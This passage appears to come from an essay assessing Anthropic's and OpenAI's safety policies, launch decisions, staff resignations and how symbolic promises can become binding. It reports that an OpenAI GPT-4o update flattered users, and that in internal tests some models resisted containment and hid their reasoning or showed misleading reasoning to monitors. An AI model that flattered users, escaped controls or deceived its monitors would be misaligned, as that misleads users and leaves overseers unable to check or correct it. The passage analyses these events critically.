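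Staff began using the early version on 24 February, the day Anthropic replaced its policy with version 3.0. The people who rewrote the policy may have known what the new model could do, or they may have finished their draft long before then. An outside evaluator with access to the drafts could find out.

### The same questions about GPT-4o

OpenAI did worse on most of the questions with its April 2025 update to GPT-4o. It had no launch rule about flattery, and it launched the update despite its expert testers' objection. It did well on the last question because it published a dated account of its mistake and a list of specific promises within about a week.

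Anthropic restricted a model that its policy would have let it sell, and OpenAI released an update that its launch tests hadn't ruled out. An auditor who checked only whether each company had followed its own release rules would have passed both decisions. The auditor would have missed that both outcomes depended on how much weight senior people gave to a danger the rules didn't mention.

This doesn't show that Anthropic is more careful than OpenAI in general. Flaws in every major operating system are more alarming than a chatbot that praises bad ideas, and Anthropic could learn from another year of the industry's experience. OpenAI would do much better on the third question for GPT-6.1 Astra, which it cancelled in September 2026.

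### What staff said in autumn 2026

Staff who speak publicly can supply some of what the documents leave out. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. Hopkins (2026), in *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk*, quotes his post: "Neither company is acting responsibly." Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet.

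David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI bears more directly on evaluations because he had led the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In October he wrote in The Atlantic that rushing from one launch to the next left too little room for care. His main argument, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), is that OpenAI finds problems by trial and error, and that this "guarantees periodic failures" on a growing scale as systems become more capable. He wanted the rigour that people expect of nuclear plants. But he also described his former colleagues as smart people who try to make good choices, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026).

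Robinson was describing a means–ends gap. His colleagues could test each model conscientiously and still rely on a method by which they would find some dangers only after harm had been done. Someone using the five questions would not detect this gap, because a company that releases a model, finds a fault and fixes it can document every step very well.

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report from November, draws on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. In internal tests, these models had been difficult or impossible to contain, and some had hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Some employees thought the problems were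 fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Several feared executives would put profit first.

Statements from two dozen sources can't establish how many employees are worried. If only 1% of a company's 3,000 staff were alarmed, a reporter could still find 30 alarmed people, and some of Mills's sources work elsewhere. People who resign in protest are also more worried than average, almost by definition. But employees who stay may keep quiet because they own shares or have signed agreements that restrict what they say, so their silence isn't good evidence that they're content.

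The proportion matters less for a factual claim. If a few engineers watched a model escape its controls in a test, it escaped, whatever their colleagues think. Such a claim can be checked against logs, which embedded evaluators may be able to see. Coxon's warning about extinction is a forecast, and three years of building models gives him only a modest advantage in making it. Hubinger's reply deserves more weight than another resignation would, because he agreed with a critic of his own employer and intended to keep working there.

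Some of the companies' replies are easier to check than others. OpenAI responded to Robinson by saying that it keeps strengthening its safety practices, which no outsider could disprove. It told Mills that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Newsradio 600 KOGO's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026) noted that OpenAI had recently held back a model over safety concerns, which is a better answer than either statement. That decision doesn't refute Robinson, though, because a company can stop one bad model and still move too fast in general.

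Anthropic conceded much of the criticism. It told Mills that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, that it might hold back even if that put it at a disadvantage, and that it had delayed the pretraining of a recent model to improve security. The delay is specific enough for an evaluator to confirm. Within a week or so, Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models. The pause fits what Mills's sources had said about the models and is some evidence against their fear that executives would ignore the danger.

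### When a symbolic policy becomes real

This may be too suspicious of policies that begin as gestures, because an organisation can come to follow them. A company might publish a safety promise mainly to impress people, then find that staff quote it in meetings, journalists ask about it and recruits join because of it. Eventually, keeping the promise may be easier than explaining why the company hasn't. Sociologists call this recoupling, and Ali and colleagues saw small signs of it. Some ethics workers got changes made by presenting them as product improvements. At a few companies, a required impact assessment now sent sensitive products to a committee for approval.

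In a larger example, OpenAI promised after the GPT-4o episode that bad behaviour could block a launch, and sixteen months later it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. Readers had good reason to regard the promise as public relations when OpenAI made it. The promise may have contributed to the cancellation, or the company may have become more worried as its models grew more powerful.

Other promises were not kept. The superalignment pledge was very specific, but outsiders couldn't see how OpenAI allocated its computing power. Anthropic's promise to pause was public and had many supporters, but the company dropped it when keeping it looked likely to become expensive. Publicity and precision help, but they don't seem to be enough unless somebody can check the promise and breaking it would harm the organisation more than keeping it. Employees can increase that harm by threatening to leave, and customers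 can do so by writing the promise into a contract.

Holding a company to its word also has a drawback when its policy is poor. Staff and journalists can pressure a developer into running every test it promised. But if models saturated those tests a year ago, running them on time and publishing the scores will leave fewer people free to write better tests.
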